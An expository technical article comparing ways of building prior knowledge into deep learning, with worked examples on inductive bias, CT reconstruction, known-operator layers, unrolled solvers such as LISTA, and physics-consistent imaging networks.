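# Ways of putting prior knowledge into deep learning: hybrid by-design models, regularisation, meta-learning and tuning compared

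## Inductive bias and the four routes by which it enters a model

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that trains networks of many layers by adjusting their parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, until the outputs match a set of examples. Many parameter settings can match the examples equally well but give different outputs on new inputs. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these solutions over another. Tom Mitchell's classic 1980 definition, as quoted in a 1995 survey by Gordon and desJardins, is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples.

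Some of this bias comes from *prior knowledge* (the prior), which is what someone knows or assumes about a problem before seeing the training data. An engineer who builds a medical scanner knows how X-rays pass through tissue, and it seems wasteful to make a network rediscover this from thousands of scans. Researchers disagree about the best way to put such knowledge into a network. Maier, Köstler and colleagues (2021), in *Known Operator Learning and Hybrid Machine Learning in Medical Imaging*, list four ways: trial and error over network designs, learning the prior from related tasks, penalising departures from it, and building it into the network by design, which they argue for.

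### Why a learner needs assumptions

Take three training points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line f(x) = x passes through all of them. So does every curve of the form

g(x) = x + c · x(x − 1)(x − 2),

whatever the number c, because the added product is zero at 0, 1 and 2. At x = 3 the line gives 3, the curve with c = 1 gives 9, and the curve with c = −1 gives −3. Most people would choose the line, but their reason is a taste for simple functions, which they brought with them.

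*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) shows how to give a learner that preference. The learner fits a polynomial with coefficients wⱼ by minimising its misfit to the data plus a sum of terms γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1, so that coefficients of higher powers of x are penalised more. With γ = 10, the cubic with the smallest penalty that passes through the three points above has c ≈ −0.01 and gives 2.94 at x = 3, so it nearly matches the line. Adding a fourth point at (3, 9) would move c towards 1 if the penalty is light. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, in contrast to a restriction bias, which would allow only straight lines and could never fit the fourth point. Large networks, like the cubic, can have several parameter settings that explain the data equally well, sometimes with quite different behaviour. Miller calls this underspecification in *Underspecification,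 inductive bias, and hybrid modeling*.

A learner with no preference at all can do no better than guess. Suppose a problem has eight possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no label, and the learner trains on five of them. The other three labels can come out in 2³ = 8 ways. If all eight are equally likely, any set of three guesses gets one and a half right on average, however clever the method behind it. David Wolpert proved the general result in 1996, in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, and it goes by the name "no free lunch". For any two algorithms,

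Σ_f [E₁(f, D) − E₂(f, D)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all possible target functions f, D is the training data, and E₁ and E₂ are the two algorithms' expected errors on inputs outside D. (Maier and colleagues call this the out-of-distribution error, which invites confusion. The theorem concerns inputs missing from the training set, and these may come from exactly the same population.)

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares cross-validation with anti-cross-validation. Cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between methods, tests each on data held back from training and keeps the best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the worst. Over all possible problems, anti-cross-validation does better than cross-validation as often as it does worse.

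How much this matters in practice depends on whether it is reasonable to count all possible target functions equally. This is a strong assumption. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) points out that under it the training labels carry no evidence about the remaining ones, as in the example with eight inputs. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems are very unlike a uniform draw from these functions. Real labels have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can produce them, and neural networks favour such labels too. To test how widely this applies, they reshaped tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays into images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, and their compressed size accounted for most of their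 accuracy on new cases.

Wolpert answers part of this. To choose an algorithm, one must show that it suits the problems that occur, as well as that those problems are not uniformly distributed. The experiments with tables are evidence of such a fit, so the two positions are closer than they look. Both imply that a learner needs some bias, but neither shows that each application needs its own. Maier and colleagues move rather quickly from the theorem to the view that successful models encode knowledge of their application. A general preference for simple functions would also satisfy the theorem, so the case for application-specific knowledge has to rest on evidence from applications.

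A second piece of theory concerns the kinds of error that assumptions cause or prevent. Let f be the true function, f̂ the function that a learner produces from a training set D, and E_D the average over many training sets of the same size. Then at any input x

E_D[(f̂(x) − f(x))²] = (E_D[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + E_D[(f̂(x) − E_D[f̂(x)])²].

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging over training sets, and the last is the variance, which measures how much the learner's answer varies from one training set to the next. The 2021 review misplaces a square in the variance. Measuring the error against noisy observations adds a noise term. This statistical bias is different from inductive bias, although a false assumption, such as a straight line imposed on a curved relationship, will produce it.

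This formula is classically read as a trade-off. Small models have high bias and low variance, large models have the reverse, and the test error falls and then rises as the model grows. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes how, in deep learning, the test error can fall a second time if the model keeps growing after it already fits the training set perfectly. Researchers call this double descent and attribute it to the training procedure implicitly favouring some solutions over others. Wilson reproduced it with simple linear models. He also compared polynomials of order 2, of order 15, and of order 15 with the penalty described above, on three problems and with varying amounts of data. The penalised polynomial matched or beat the other two throughout.

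So the decomposition still holds, but the number of parameters is a poor guide to variance. Maier and colleagues write that prior knowledge is the only known way to reduce bias and variance together. That seems right for a training set of fixed size, if "prior knowledge" includes preferences that nobody wrote down. More data would also lower the variance, but medical imaging researchers often cannot get more.

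### Computed tomography as an inverse problem

Computed tomography (CT) makes the need for assumptions easy to see. A scanner sends X-rays through a body from many angles and records how much of each ray arrives. The task is to recover the image of the inside from these readings. In symbols,

y = Hx + noise,

where x is the unknown image, written as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, and each row of the matrix H records how far one ray travels through each pixel. Recovering x from y is an *inverse problem*.

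Suppose a scanner measures a square image of four pixels with rays along its rows and columns. An image with ones in the top-left and bottom-right corners and zeros elsewhere gives a total of 1 on every ray. So does the image with ones in the other two corners. The difference between them is a pattern z with Hz = 0, where H is the matrix that maps an image to its readings, so adding any multiple of z to an image leaves the readings unchanged. The set of all such patterns is the null space, or kernel, of H. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) describes its members as "invisible" to the imaging system. A diagonal ray would distinguish the two images, but every further view takes time and adds radiation.

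Real scans with few views have the same gap on a larger scale. A null space must exist whenever there are fewer measurements than unknowns (*The troublesome kernel*, 2020). One test case in *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning* (Maier, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) has 90 views with 256 detector readings each. That gives 23,040 measurements for an image of 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, so at least 42,496 independent patterns are invisible to the scan.

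Finer pixels make matters worse. According to *Questions of Uniqueness and Resolution in Reconstruction From Projections*, a book on the mathematics of scanning, Kennan Smith proved that smooth objects of the same outline can differ almost arbitrarily and still have identical projections in finitely many directions. Smith also proved that if the object belongs to a finite-dimensional family of functions, a single projection from almost any angle determines it. The contrast is instructive, since what removes the ambiguity in the second case is an assumption about the object. (It is also a result about complete projections; a detector delivers a limited number of noisy readings.)

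Noise adds a difficulty of its own. H shrinks some patterns almost to nothing, and undoing the shrinkage magnifies the noise along with them. Reconstruction methods therefore usually look for an image that balances two demands:

x̂ = the x that minimises ½‖Hx − y‖² + λR(x).

The first term measures the misfit to the readings, R(x) is large for implausible images, and λ sets the balance between them. Changing the image within the null space doesn't change the misfit, so R alone determines that part of the image.

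*DM4CT* (Shi, Pelt and Batenburg, 2026) shows how much R can contribute. On medical scans with only 20 viewing angles and mild noise, filtered back-projection, the classical direct formula, reached a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR, a measure of image accuracy in decibels, where higher is better) of 9.89. A hand-written preference for smooth regions raised it to 26.28, cutting the mean squared error roughly fortyfold. SwinIR, a network trained on example images, reached 29.92.

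A wrong prior fills gaps in the measurements with false structure. Bhadra and colleagues use the term "hallucination" for false features that come from the prior and that the measurements could not have produced. In a medical image, the prior might add a lesion that does not exist, or smooth away a real one because nothing like it occurred in the training images.

### The four routes

The most common way to find a good network is for a person to try one design after another until something works. Machine learning students jokingly call this "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts parameters in small steps. Maier and colleagues list it first among their four routes, and bias enters through the designs that are kept. A convolutional layer, for example, applies the same small filter all over an image, which builds in the assumption that a pattern means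 the same thing wherever it appears.

Meta-learning acquires the prior from many related tasks, so a new task needs few examples. Regularisation, in the 2021 review's sense, adds a term to the training loss that grows when the network departs from a known law. A hybrid by-design model fixes known operations as parts of the computation and learns only the rest. In CT, the fixed part might be the step that projects readings back along their rays.

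Maier and colleagues judge the hybrids most promising. They object that a training penalty guarantees nothing once training ends, and that no meta-learning method had yet beaten ordinary deep learning in practical use. For hybrids, they cite a theorem that each known operation built into the network lowers a bound on its maximum error. Maier's own group produced that theorem and many of the hybrids in the review, so the review advocates for hybrids as well as surveying them. It is also partly a reply to Richard Sutton, who argued in 2019 that general methods overtake hand-built ones as computing power grows.

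von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, sort much of the same territory by a different principle, the point at which knowledge enters the learning process. It can enter through the training data, as when engineers add simulated examples to real ones, or through the hypothesis set, the collection of functions that the learner can choose from. It can enter through the learning algorithm, typically as an extra loss term. Or it can serve as a check on the final hypothesis, so that users discard predictions that break a known constraint.

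In this scheme, hybrids belong to the hypothesis set and training penalties to the learning algorithm. Simulated data and the final check have no separate route in the 2021 list. Meta-learning has no obvious place in the taxonomy, because von Rueden and colleagues count only knowledge that exists before and apart from the data. Their scheme is the more useful of the two for judging how firmly a prior holds, because knowledge that shapes the hypothesis set can constrain every output, whereas knowledge in the data or the loss only influences which function training arrives at.

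### Two meanings of regularisation, two of tuning

Regularisation is a loose word, and it covers two procedures that differ in what they adjust and when. With a *training penalty*, the designer adjusts the network's weights θ once, to minimise

Σᵢ L(f_θ(yᵢ), xᵢ) + λP(f_θ(yᵢ), yᵢ).

Here L compares the network's image with the true one, and P measures how far the network's image violates a known law, for instance by projecting it again and comparing the result with the readings. P can be computed without the true image, so unlabelled scans can be used for this term. P is not used after training, so if the network's image from a new scan contradicts the readings, nothing corrects it.

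A *learned regulariser* replaces R in the CT formula above. Researchers first train a function R_θ to score images, with lower scores for more plausible ones, and then freeze it. For every new scan, a solver adjusts the image x until the misfit to the readings and the score R_θ(x) are jointly small. This uses the scanner matrix H for every patient but requires a new optimisation each time. The objection that a penalty acts only during training does not apply here, and Maier and colleagues list learned regularisers among their hybrid methods for image reconstruction.

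Tuning is just as ambiguous. It can mean searching over architectures and settings, such as the number of layers or the value of λ, by training each candidate separately and scoring it on held-out data. In *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction*, Maier, Kachelrieß and colleagues (2026) gave this job to a language-model agent, a program that edits code, runs it and reads the result. The agent invented no new method, but it implemented 26 reconstruction methods and tuned each over 20 rounds. In each round it changed one thing, ran a short job under a fixed time limit, and kept or discarded the change according to the score. The held-out score seems to remain a reliable guide even after a long search, since Goldblum and colleagues found that choosing among many models by cross-validation led to little overfitting.

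Fine-tuning takes a network trained on a large general dataset and trains it further on examples of the new task. von Rueden and colleagues mention networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then on simulated physics. The prior lies in the weights and comes from the earlier data. In a search, the prior lies in the set of candidates and comes from whoever chose them. The 2021 list can accommodate search but not fine-tuning, and the two form a single route only in that both adjust something general by trial until it fits.

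### Where the routes compete

Advocates of these routes disagree about four things. The first is how many training examples each route needs, since people often add a prior to reduce that number. The second is whether the trained model can ignore its prior, as the penalty formula suggests it might and a fixed layer seems to prevent. The third is how each route handles distribution shift, a difference between the training data and the data the model is used on, such as data from a new scanner or a disease absent from the training set. The fourth, raised by Sutton, is whether hand-built structure still helps once data and computing power are plentiful.

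## Hybrid by design: known operations and unrolled algorithms inside the network

Advocates of hybrid by-design models give two reasons for fixing the known steps of a calculation and training only the rest. Estimating a known step from examples gains nothing and adds error, and a step built into the model still runs on every new input after training ends. In their 2021 review, Maier and colleagues write that such models are "taking over" in image reconstruction and analysis. The fixed part ranges from a single formula to a complete iterative solver, and the case is stronger for some of these than for others.

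### Known operators as layers

A *known operator* is a fixed, differentiable operation that theory supplies and that serves as a layer of a network. CT gives the standard example. When a scan is complete, the smallest image (in the sense of squared pixel values) that satisfies y = Hx is

x̂ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y.

Here (HHᵀ)⁻¹ corrects the readings, and Hᵀ back-projects them, which means that it spreads each corrected reading along the path of its ray and adds up the contributions at every pixel. For standard scanning geometries the correction amounts to a convolution K, a single filter that slides along the readings. This gives the classical filtered back-projection. Scanners whose rays fan out from a point also need a weight for each reading, and these weights form a diagonal matrix W. Finally, tissue can't absorb a negative amount of radiation, so the function ReLU sets negative pixels to zero:

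x̂ = ReLU(HᵀKWy).

Maier, Syben and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds* that this is already a neural network. (They write it as y = ReLU(AᵀKWx), where x is the readings, y is the image and A is H.) W is a layer that multiplies each input by a number, K is a convolutional layer, Hᵀ is a fully connected layer and ReLU is a common activation function. When the scan is complete, theory supplies every weight, so no training is needed.

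Training becomes useful when the scanner covers too few angles, because the formula loses brightness in the areas that the missing rays would have crossed. The group kept Hᵀ fixed and trained W and K on example scans. For the 90-view scan described earlier, Hᵀ has about 1.5 billion entries, while W has 23,040 and K a few hundred. In practice, software computes the effect of Hᵀ by tracing rays, without storing the matrix.

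Gradient descent can train a layer that sits in front of a fixed one if the error can be propagated back through the fixed layer. For Hᵀ, this means multiplying the image error by H, so the software projects the error image as the scanner would project a body. A known operator only needs a gradient, or at least a subgradient (a substitute for the slope at kinks), with respect to its inputs. Fourier transforms, eigenvalue computations and even sorting qualify.

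The trained weights made up for much of the lost brightness without slowing the reconstruction. W also kept its original meaning, so the group could plot the weights and compare them with those of earlier work. The trained weights resembled a set that Schäfer and colleagues had proposed on intuition. Being able to inspect the weights in this way is a good argument for hybrids in medicine, where an engineer may have to explain a reconstruction. However, W and K suit one scanning geometry, and a new one requires retraining.

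In the same paper, Maier and colleagues used the method to find a missing formula for converting projections from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which are usually parallel, into the diverging geometry of an X-ray machine, so that a doctor could overlay the two images. Every step follows from theory, but one requires the inverse of a very large matrix. They guessed that this inverse behaves like a convolution followed by a weight for each position. They trained only the convolution and the weights, on simulated objects, and then applied the result to 15 projections from a real MRI scanner. The images looked sharper than those from the older method, which interpolates ray by ray. This visual comparison supports the guess but doesn't show how accurate the new formula is.

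### An error bound and what it leaves open

The 2019 paper also contains the theorem that the 2021 review cites in favour of hybrids. Suppose that the true function consists of two steps, f(x) = g(u(x)), and that a network approximates them by ĝ and û. Adding and subtracting g(û(x)) gives

|g(u(x)) − ĝ(û(x))| ≤ |g(u(x)) − g(û(x))| + |g(û(x)) − ĝ(û(x))| ≤ l·‖e_u‖ + ε_g.

Here e_u is the error of û, ε_g is the largest error of ĝ, and l is the Lipschitz constant of g, the largest factor by which g can magnify a difference between two inputs. The same argument works for any number of steps:

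|error| ≤ Σᵢ lᵢ‖eᵢ‖,

where eᵢ is the error of the layer that approximates step i and lᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of everything that follows it. If û is off by at most 0.01, ĝ by at most 0.02, and g magnifies differences up to threefold, the total error is at most 0.05. Replacing û by the true u reduces this to 0.02, and replacing ĝ by the true g reduces it to 0.03. A known layer contributes zero.

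This is a bound on the worst case. It doesn't describe the average error, and it contains no term for the number of training examples. Maier, Schebesch and colleagues (2017), in *Precision Learning*, which has the first version of the theorem, state that they did not show the bound to be tight. That matters when comparing a hybrid with an ordinary network, because a lower ceiling on the error does not imply a lower error. An ordinary network also has no need to pass through the same intermediate steps. Its layers may match none of the uᵢ and still produce the right output. (In their 2026 risk estimator, Maier and colleagues replace the worst case by the expected error for a given number of examples.)

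The theorem also assumes that the fixed operation is the true one. If it is wrong, its error stays in the sum, and training can reduce the damage only by adjusting the other layers to compensate. A designer can't always tell in advance whether a piece of knowledge is correct enough. The 2019 paper acknowledges having no way to predict the benefit of a known operator before running the experiment.

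Small-scale experiments are encouraging. The 2017 paper studied X-ray material decomposition, which estimates how much of a given material each ray has crossed. X-rays fade exponentially with the thickness of the material, so taking the negative logarithm of a reading undoes this known effect. The group put a biopsy needle into an artificial pelvis, X-rayed it at three energies, and trained a small network to predict the amount of metal behind each pixel. They scored the predictions with the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns in two images and is 100% when the images are identical. The network scored 54.1% on raw readings, 63.1% when a fixed logarithm was applied first, 73.8% with a fixed polynomial expansion instead, and 88.4% with both.

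However, the correlation with the true amounts rose only from 95.0% to 95.5%. Evidently the network could find the needle without the fixed steps, which mainly cleaned up the background. All the data came from one object on one machine. The polynomial expansion is a common approximation, not a law of physics, so part of the gain came from good feature design.

Frangi-Net, a network for finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina, is a better test, because it competes with a strong general model. It starts from a classical filter by Frangi and colleagues. At each pixel the filter measures how sharply the brightness curves in the two main directions, which gives two eigenvalues, λ₁ and λ₂, with |λ₁| smaller than |λ₂|. Along a vessel the brightness hardly changes, and across it the change is steep. The "vesselness" of a dark tube is zero if λ₂ is negative, and otherwise

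V = exp(−R²/2β²) · (1 − exp(−S²/2c²)), with R = |λ₁|/|λ₂| and S² = λ₁² + λ₂².

The first factor is small for round blobs, and the second is small where the image is nearly flat. With β = 0.5 and c = 2, a tube with eigenvalues 0.2 and 4 scores 0.86, and a blob with eigenvalues 4 and 4 scores 0.13.

In Frangi-Net, the filters that measure curvature at eight scales are trainable, while the computation of the eigenvalues and the vesselness formula are fixed layers. Frangi-Net reached an AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen vessel pixel gets a higher score than a randomly chosen background pixel) of about 0.960 with less than 6% of the parameters of U-Net, a widely used convolutional network for marking regions in images. With a trainable guided filter in front of it to remove noise, it reached 0.972 with 8.5% of the parameters. U-Net reached 0.974, and Maier and colleagues report that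 the difference between 0.972 and 0.974 is not statistically significant.

This shows that a hybrid can be much smaller at nearly the same accuracy. It doesn't show a gain in accuracy, which a reader of the theorem might have expected. Without the extra filter, the AUC was 0.960, against 0.974 for U-Net, so the classical formula lowered accuracy until a more flexible layer made up for it.

### Unrolling an iterative solver

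Many inverse problems have no direct formula like filtered back-projection, so the standard method is an iterative solver, which improves an estimate step by step. An *unrolled algorithm* is a network whose layers are the successive steps of such a solver, with some quantities in each step learned. Researchers also call the technique deep unfolding.

The original example is sparse recovery, where most entries of the unknown x are zero. To find x, one minimises

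½‖Hx − y‖² + α Σᵢ|xᵢ|.

As in the CT formula, this is a misfit plus a penalty, here on non-zero entries. The misfit is smooth, but the penalty has a kink at zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't suit it. The iterative soft-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) handles the two terms in turn. At the current estimate x it replaces the misfit by a simple parabola that lies above it everywhere. This requires a constant L that is at least the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH. Then it minimises the parabola plus the penalty, which can be done one entry at a time. The result is

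x_new = S_{α/L}( x + (1/L)·Hᵀ(y − Hx) ), where S_t(v) = sign(v)·max(|v| − t, 0).

The part in brackets is a gradient step that reduces the misfit. The soft-thresholding function S_t then sets entries with magnitude below t to zero and moves the rest towards zero by t.

With two unknowns, a single measurement H = [1, 0.5], a reading y = 1 and a penalty α = 0.1, the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH is L = 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so the step size 1/L is 0.8 and the threshold α/L is 0.08. From a starting estimate of zero, the first gradient step gives 0.8 · (1, 0.5) = (0.8, 0.4), and thresholding gives (0.72, 0.32). The predicted reading is then 0.88, which is 0.12 below y. The second gradient step adds 0.8 · 0.12 · (1, 0.5) = (0.096, 0.048), and thresholding gives (0.736, 0.288).

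ISTA approaches the solution, (0.9, 0), slowly. The first step made the second entry nonzero, and each later step reduces it by only 0.032. ISTA needs eleven steps to bring the second entry to zero, and two more to bring the first entry within 0.001 of 0.9.

A higher initial threshold keeps the second entry at zero from the start. The table compares ISTA with a version that has the same step size of 0.8 but a separate, hand-chosen threshold for each layer.

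| Layer | ISTA, threshold always 0.08 | Threshold of this layer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.72, 0.32) | 0.4 | (0.4, 0) |
| 2 | (0.736, 0.288) | 0.24 | (0.64, 0) |
| 3 | (0.752, 0.256) | 0.144 | (0.784, 0) |
| 4 | (0.768, 0.224) | 0.0864 | (0.870, 0) |
| 5 | (0.784, 0.192) | 0.0741 | (0.9, 0) |

Five layers now reach the solution exactly. If the step size is also free, one layer is enough, since a step of 1.8 and a threshold of 0.9 turn zero into (1.8 − 0.9, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.9, 0). But this layer is tuned to y = 1. For y = 0.5 it returns (0, 0), while the correct solution is (0.4, 0). Adding a second layer with step 1 and threshold 0.1 makes the network exact for every y between 0.875 and 1. Training searches for such values automatically over the range of readings in the examples, and the network is fast because it specialises in that range. ISTA is slower because its settings must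 work for every y. Moreau and Bruna (2016) describe ISTA as a generic method that uses neither the structure of the particular problem nor the distribution of its inputs, whereas a trained version can use both.

The trained version is the learned iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, LISTA, and it comes from Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*. They wanted sparse codes as features for real-time recognition, and iterative solvers were too slow. An earlier and simpler encoder, with one linear layer and a sigmoid, generally failed to predict sparse codes, according to the group's page at NYU, so they copied the structure of the solver. Multiplying out the ISTA step and giving each layer k its own numbers yields the LISTA layer:

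x_{k+1} = S_{βₖ}( W¹ₖ y + W²ₖ xₖ ).

With W¹ₖ = Hᵀ/L, W²ₖ = I − HᵀH/L and βₖ = α/L, this is exactly ISTA. Training can therefore start from a working algorithm instead of the random weights used in an ordinary network. A second version in the paper, which unrolls coordinate descent instead of ISTA, reached the same approximation error as coordinate descent itself with a tenth of the computation.

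### Choosing what to learn

LISTA learns the matrices and thresholds, but a designer can make fewer or more quantities learnable. In the survey *Deep Unfolding*, Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025) distinguish four designs by how much of the solver can change during training.

The most conservative design learns only the solver's settings, such as step sizes and thresholds. H remains in the formula, so the trained network can work with a different H, and sometimes with a problem of a different size. One such network chooses the signals that a radio base station sends from its antennas, and it can often be used for a station with a different number of antennas without retraining.

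The second design also learns the quantities that define the problem. In LISTA, the main example, learned matrices replace H. Each layer can then optimise a slightly different objective, which helps when the formula being minimised is only a proxy for what the user wants. However, a new H usually requires new training.

The third design keeps the classical step and adds a learned correction:

x_{k+1} = T(xₖ) + Δ(xₖ, y; θₖ),

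where T is the solver's own update and Δ is a small network. (Hybrids of mechanistic equations with a learned correction, common in the natural sciences, follow the same pattern.) A wireless example allocates transmission power among pairs of devices that interfere with one another. The classical algorithm computes a weight for each pair, and two small networks supply a factor and an offset to adjust it. All pairs share the parameters of these networks, so the model works for any number of pairs.

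The fourth design replaces whole computations with neural networks and keeps only the order in which the solver passes information. In ISTA, for example, a small convolutional network could replace the soft-thresholding function S, called the proximal step because it finds a nearby point with a lower penalty. Imaging researchers have a particular reason to do this because, according to Habring and Holler (2023) in *Neural-Network-Based Regularization Methods for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, hand-written descriptions of plausible images seemed to have reached the limit of their performance, since real images are too complicated for them. Some researchers have also unrolled suitable optimisation problems to obtain layers much like the attention layers of a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

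Shlezinger and colleagues compared the four designs on robust principal component analysis, which splits a table of data into a part with a few underlying patterns and a part with scattered outliers. They used simulated tables of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers with five patterns and outliers in 10% of the entries. Each unrolled network had ten layers. The solver, with settings tuned by hand, needed more than 100,000 iterations to converge.

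All four networks performed about equally well when they had the correct description of the problem, and all did far better than the solver after ten steps. The smallest had 30 trainable parameters, three per layer, while the two designs with convolutional networks had about three million and ten million. So when the known part is right, there may be almost nothing left to learn except how to reach a solution in fewer steps.

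They then gave the networks a noisy version of the problem description, and the results diverged. The second design did best by a clear margin. Training had difficulty moving the fourth away from the faulty description, which it used only as a starting point, and it did worse despite having by far the most parameters. All the networks still beat the solver. This is a single simulated task, but it suggests that how much freedom a network has matters less than whether that freedom lets it correct the part of the knowledge that is wrong.

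Training all ten layers at once from the final output worked poorly. The best results came from training the layers one after another, each with the earlier ones frozen, and then adjusting them all together. Layer-by-layer training is possible because every layer of an unrolled solver produces an estimate of the answer that can be compared with the truth, unlike the middle layers of an ordinary network.

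### What theory guarantees

The mathematics of LISTA is unusually complete for a neural network, and it supports the argument that known things need not be learned. Suppose that a LISTA network with very many layers recovers every sufficiently sparse x from noiseless readings y = Hx. Consider a signal x* with a single positive entry. Once the network has arrived at x*, another layer must leave it there, so in that entry

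x* = W²x* + W¹Hx* − β, or (I − W² − W¹H)x* = −β.

The network must also recover the signal 2x*, which gives 2(I − W² − W¹H)x* = −β. This doubles the left side of the equation for x* but leaves the right side unchanged, so both must be zero. As the layers go on, the thresholds must shrink to zero and the two matrices must satisfy W² = I − W¹H. Melnyk and Neumayer (2026) give the full proof in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, and it goes back to Chen and colleagues (2018).

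The first condition is needed because ISTA with a constant threshold converges to the minimiser of the misfit plus the penalty, which differs from the true signal. In the example above, the signal (1, 0) produces the reading 1, and ISTA ends at (0.9, 0) because the penalty pulls every entry towards zero. A network can recover the signal itself only if that pull fades.

The second condition means that one of the two matrices is redundant. With it, the layer becomes

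x_{k+1} = S_{βₖ}( xₖ − Wₖ(Hxₖ − y) ),

in which H has returned as a known operator. Later work showed that even W need not be learned. One can compute it in advance from H, by an optimisation that makes each row of W respond to one column of H and as little as possible to the others. Each layer then keeps a step size and a threshold, and a network with K layers has 2K trainable numbers. With 250 readings, 500 unknowns and 16 layers, LISTA has about six million parameters, and this version, ALISTA, has 32. Melnyk and Neumayer report that it performs as well as LISTA in experiments.

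For suitable weights and noiseless readings, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor with every layer. With noise, it shrinks to a level proportional to the noise. The guarantee requires (2s − 1)μ < 1, where s is the number of non-zero entries and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the columns of H are after scaling to equal length. The example doesn't meet this condition, because with a single measurement the two columns of H can't differ in direction, so μ = 1. The signals (1, 0) and (0, 2) both produce the reading 1. The penalty is lower for the first, whose entries are smaller, and no choice of thresholds could recover both.

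These theorems show that good weights exist. The thresholds in the proof depend on the worst error over all possible signals, which nobody can compute, so training has to approximate them from examples. Shlezinger and colleagues stress that nothing in these results ensures that standard training finds the right values, and they describe guarantees about training as scarce. Karan and colleagues prove one for a related solver, in which the matrices stay fixed and a small network learns the function that replaces S. If the entries of the signal are independent, training brings the expected error as close as desired to that of the best version of the solver, which knows the signal's true distribution. This assumption does not hold for medical images, whose pixels are far from independent.

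An unrolled network with separate parameters in every layer in effect uses a different penalty at each step. Melnyk and Neumayer note that we can then no longer interpret the network as minimising one fixed loss, so it is unclear how closely it still follows the original algorithm. They also see this freedom to vary the parameters as the method's main strength, because a network that adjusts all parts of the solver can also correct for errors in H.

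### Scanner physics in every layer

Imaging researchers have developed several designs that use H repeatedly inside the network, and MRI suits them well. McCann and Unser (2019) explain in *Biomedical Image Reconstruction* that an MRI scanner in effect measures the Fourier transform of the image at selected points, so each reading is the strength of one wave pattern that spans the whole picture. A more accurate model first multiplies the image by the receiving coil's sensitivity, which varies from place to place and which the operator measures during calibration. Skipping some of the wave patterns makes the scan faster and leaves gaps for the network to fill.

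A *data-consistency layer* makes the network's image match the scanner's measurements. It computes the image's Fourier transform, replaces its values with the measured ones where they exist, and transforms the result back into an image. Suppose the true image has two pixels, (3, 1). Its Fourier transform consists of their sum, 4, and their difference, 2, and the scanner measures only the sum. If the network proposes (2.5, 0.5), with sum 3 and difference 2, the layer replaces the 3 with 4 and returns the correct image, (3, 1). If the network proposes (2, 1), with sum 3 and difference 1, the layer returns (2.5, 1.5). This image matches the measured sum but is still wrong, because the layer cannot correct the difference without a measurement of it.

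So the layer removes one kind of error completely and leaves the other to the learned part. When readings are noisy, one wouldn't want to copy them exactly, and the layer can solve a small optimisation problem in place of the substitution:

x_new = the x that minimises ‖Hx − y‖² + λ‖x − z‖²,

where z is the network's image and λ expresses how much to trust it. For a single coil this amounts to a weighted average, (reading + λ · network's value)/(1 + λ), at every measured point. With λ = 0.25, the sum in the example becomes (4 + 0.25 · 3)/1.25 = 3.8. With several coils there is no such shortcut, and the layer runs a short iterative solver. Networks of this type usually alternate between learned layers that clean up the image and data-consistency layers that bring it back to the readings.

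The *variational network* of Hammernik and colleagues, developed for MRI, unrolls gradient descent on a misfit plus a learned penalty. One layer computes

x_new = x − λHᵀ(Hx − y) − Σⱼ Kⱼᵀφⱼ(Kⱼx).

The second term on the right is the familiar step towards the readings, with H built from the coil sensitivities, the Fourier transform and the sampling pattern. In the third term, each Kⱼ is a small filter that responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a speckle. The learned curve φⱼ determines how strongly to suppress a response of a given size, and Kⱼᵀ turns the suppressed part back into an image to subtract. A curve that suppresses weak responses and preserves strong ones would remove noise and keep edges. The filters, the curves and λ are trainable and can differ between layers. There are few enough filters that a researcher can inspect each one and its curve.

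*Learned primal-dual*, by Jonas Adler and Ozan Öktem, grew out of CT. It unrolls a solver that keeps two quantities, the image x and a companion h with the same format as the readings. Each layer updates them in turn:

h_new = Γ(h, Hx, y), x_new = Λ(x, Hᵀh_new).

In the classical solver, Γ and Λ are formulas derived from the misfit and the penalty. Here they are small convolutional networks, while the projection H and back-projection Hᵀ between them stay fixed. The network can therefore work on the readings as well as on the image. This helps with defects such as a faulty detector element, which affects a few neighbouring readings in each view but leaves rings across the whole reconstructed image.

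These designs build in much the same physics but enforce it to different degrees. A network that ends with an exact data-consistency layer can't return an image that contradicts the readings. A variational network takes a step towards the readings in every layer, but the learned filters in the same layer can partly undo that step. In learned primal-dual, the last operation is the learned network Λ, so agreement with the readings depends on training. The claim that built-in knowledge remains in force is therefore true in the sense that the operation always runs, but how much it constrains the output depends on what comes after it.

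### Layers repeated until they settle

An unrolled network stops after a fixed number of layers, whether or not it has converged. It also has to keep the intermediate results of all layers in memory during training, which limits the depth when images are large. *Deep equilibrium models*, which Bai, Kolter and Koltun introduced in 2019, avoid both problems. They use a single layer f with one set of weights θ and repeat it until the output no longer changes. The answer is the fixed point

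x* = f(x*, y; θ).

To train the model, one needs to know how x* changes with θ. Differentiating both sides of the equation gives

dx*/dθ = (I − ∂f/∂x)⁻¹ ∂f/∂θ,

with the derivatives on the right taken at x*. This requires only the final answer, so the memory needed doesn't grow with the number of repetitions, and the solver is free to reach x* by any method.

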